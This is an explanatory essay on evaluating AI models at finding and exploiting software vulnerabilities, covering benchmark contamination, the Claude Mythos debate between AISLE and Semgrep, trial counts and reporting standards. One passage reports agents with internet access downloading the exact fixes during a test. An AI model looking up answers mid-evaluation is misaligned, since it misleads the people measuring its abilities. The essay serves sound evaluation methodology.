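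A test can set a goal on a real system and check whether the agent reaches it, which doesn't require a complete list of the system's flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of this kind, with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, up from 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the most difficult group.

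### Answers the model has already seen

A model can score well on a known flaw because its training data included a description of the flaw or the fix. RealVuln's applications are public, and Pellew and Raza think some or all of them were probably in the models' training data.

To address this problem, OpenAI built a test from flaws that were at most three months old. GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, where models try to turn known V8 flaws into working attacks, but it scored 39.0% on the flaws from June to August 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol dropped from 78.5% to 5.5%. Memory of the older flaws may explain only part of these drops. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that ExploitBench gives partial credit for 16 steps towards full control, while OpenAI describes the newer results in terms of the final step. The newer flaws may also be harder. But Astra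 was well ahead of Sol on both sets, so its lead does not depend on old flaws.

An agent can also look up the answer during the test. GPT-5.5 solved 122 of the 137 Linux tasks when Lee and colleagues allowed internet access, and 106 when they did not. According to the logs, agents with access opened or downloaded the exact fixes for some of the flaws. The runs with internet access also gave agents full administrator rights, which many real attackers would lack, so the difference is not due to the internet alone.

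### Could smaller models find what Mythos found?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, as a leap in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. More than 99% of the vulnerabilities the model had found were still unpatched, so Anthropic could describe only a few, and the debate that followed was mainly about two of them. One is in FreeBSD's code for sharing files over a network, which can copy up to 400 bytes into a space with 96 bytes left. The other is in OpenBSD's handling of network connections and depends on numbers so far apart that comparing them gives contradictory results.

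Within two days, Fort reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that small, cheap models could recover much of the same analysis. Fort is the founder of AISLE, the security company behind HoF-Bench. He gave eight models the vulnerable FreeBSD function with some background, and all eight found the flaw in one attempt. The OpenBSD flaw was much harder, and only one of the eight explained it fully. Some prompts included hints such as "consider wraparound behavior", and Fort acknowledged that his results were an upper limit on what the models would achieve without help.

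A reader pointed out that one of the models also reported a vulnerability in the repaired FreeBSD function, so Fort repeated the test on both versions. Six models completed three runs each on each version. They flagged the vulnerable function in all 18 runs, but they also flagged the repaired one in 12 of 18.

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (April 17, 2026) objected that AISLE's prompts had revealed the answer. Semgrep asked five models simply to find the vulnerability, eight times each, first in the whole file and then in the isolated function. The table counts the runs in which the main finding named the right function and gave at least part of the right explanation.

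| Flaw and model | Whole file | Function only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FreeBSD, GPT-5.4 | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| FreeBSD, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| OpenBSD, GPT-5.4 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| OpenBSD, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Choosing the function for the model was clearly a large part of the work. But Semgrep's claim that the models needed "extremely revealing hints" is too strong for FreeBSD, where the isolated function was enough for these two models. The scoring rule also affected the results. In seven of its eight whole-file runs on FreeBSD, Claude named the right function after reporting something else. It scored zero, but would have scored seven if any mention counted. The automatic scoring also gave one DeepSeek R1 answer on OpenBSD full marks for containing the right keywords, even though its conclusion was that the code was safe.

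AISLE had already tested models on more than isolated functions. Fort's *System Over Model* describes a simple scanner that gives a cheap model each file in turn, with a written briefing and several rounds of sceptical review. Given the whole FreeBSD file, six models found the known flaw in 13 of 18 runs and reported it in the repaired version only once. GPT-5.4 found it in all three of its runs, a higher rate than in Semgrep's test, so the scanner probably helped.

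The scanner then searched the full FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files. Hundreds of findings passed the scanner's own review, and AISLE examined the 30 to 40 that ranked highest. Some were real, previously unfixed bugs, but Fort does not say how many were false. A critic replied in the discussion of the essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* that AISLE had rediscovered only the simpler FreeBSD flaw this way and not the one in OpenBSD.

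Everyone in the exchange had a commercial interest. Anthropic sells access to its models. AISLE sells a system that uses several companies' models, and argues that the system matters more than the model. Semgrep sells a conventional analyser, and concluded that models work best when conventional software first picks out suspicious code. These interests don't make any of the results wrong, and both AISLE and Semgrep published material that others can check.

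The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found that Mythos was a large advance in building attacks, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but that its advantage in finding flaws was unclear. Companies using Mythos disclosed far more serious vulnerabilities in April and May, but they had also started spending much more on the search. A test to settle the question would have to give Mythos and the smaller models the same projects, budget and reviewers, and count false alarms as well as discoveries. None of the tests in the dispute did this.

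### How many trials does a comparison need?

A few runs leave a wide range of possible detection rates. If a model misses a flaw in all eight runs, as Claude did with the OpenBSD file, its true detection rate could still be as high as 31% (the upper 95% limit). If it finds a flaw in all three runs, the rate could be as low as 37%. In *System Over Model, Tested*, the security researcher clearbluejar ran AISLE's scanner with two open models. Both seemed to miss the FreeBSD flaw at first, but a second run gave a different result.

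Some rankings deliberately count only one run per model. MindFort, a security vendor, uses each model's best run. GPT-5.6 Sol's best score was 61, but it averaged about 38 over five runs. Grok 4.6 leads with 114 points from its only run, so readers can't tell from the ranking how often it would do that well.

Suppose that one model detects flaws 50% of the time and another 60%. The number of independent trials that each model needs is approximately:

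*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of seeing a difference where none exists to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% power). With these rates:

*n* = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.01 ≈ 384

A slightly more careful version of the formula gives 388, so about 390 trials per model is a reasonable target. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of trials needed, so telling 50% from 55% takes about 1,560 per model.

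Few of the tests described here are that large. On V8, GPT-5.5 solved 49 of 103 tasks and GPT-5.4 solved 36. If the two models were equally good and their results independent, a gap at least this wide would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

Testing two models on the same flaws can reduce the number needed to tell them apart, because only flaws that one finds and the other misses count towards the difference. If one model finds 60% and the other 50%, but they disagree on only 20% of flaws, about 155 flaws are enough. Repeating runs on a small set is less efficient, because runs on the same flaw tend to give similar results. Ten runs on each of 39 flaws carry less information than one run on each of 390.

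### What a useful report states

A useful report gives the number of runs per flaw and how much the results varied, so that readers can tell a typical run from a lucky one. It also gives both precision and recall. For example, Grok 4.20 had the highest precision in RealVuln, but it missed almost three quarters of the flaws.

Testers should report the full prompt and any files, functions or types of flaw they selected in advance. They should also report whether the model had internet access and whether the flaws were public before its training ended.

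The cost per solved task should include failed attempts. In SEC-bench Pro, GPT-5.5 cost about $19 per solved task and Claude Opus 4.6 about $72. GLM-5 was cheap per attempt but solved so few tasks that each success on V8 cost more than $450. These figures exclude the cost of human review.

Finally, readers need to know who judged the findings, whether the judges had a stake in the result, and how they chose which findings to check, a detail that Anthropic left out of its Glasswing figures. With invented numbers, a short report could read like this:

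The agent searched a vulnerable and a repaired version of each of 400 projects, five times per version. All the flaws became public after the model's training ended. The prompt didn't specify a file or type of flaw, and the agent had no internet access. An average run found 52% of the flaws, and single runs ranged from 48% to 55%. The agent also reported the same flaw in 9% of the repaired versions. Two outside reviewers independently checked a random sample of 300 reports and judged 61% of them real. Each confirmed flaw cost $40 in model use and took 50 minutes of review.
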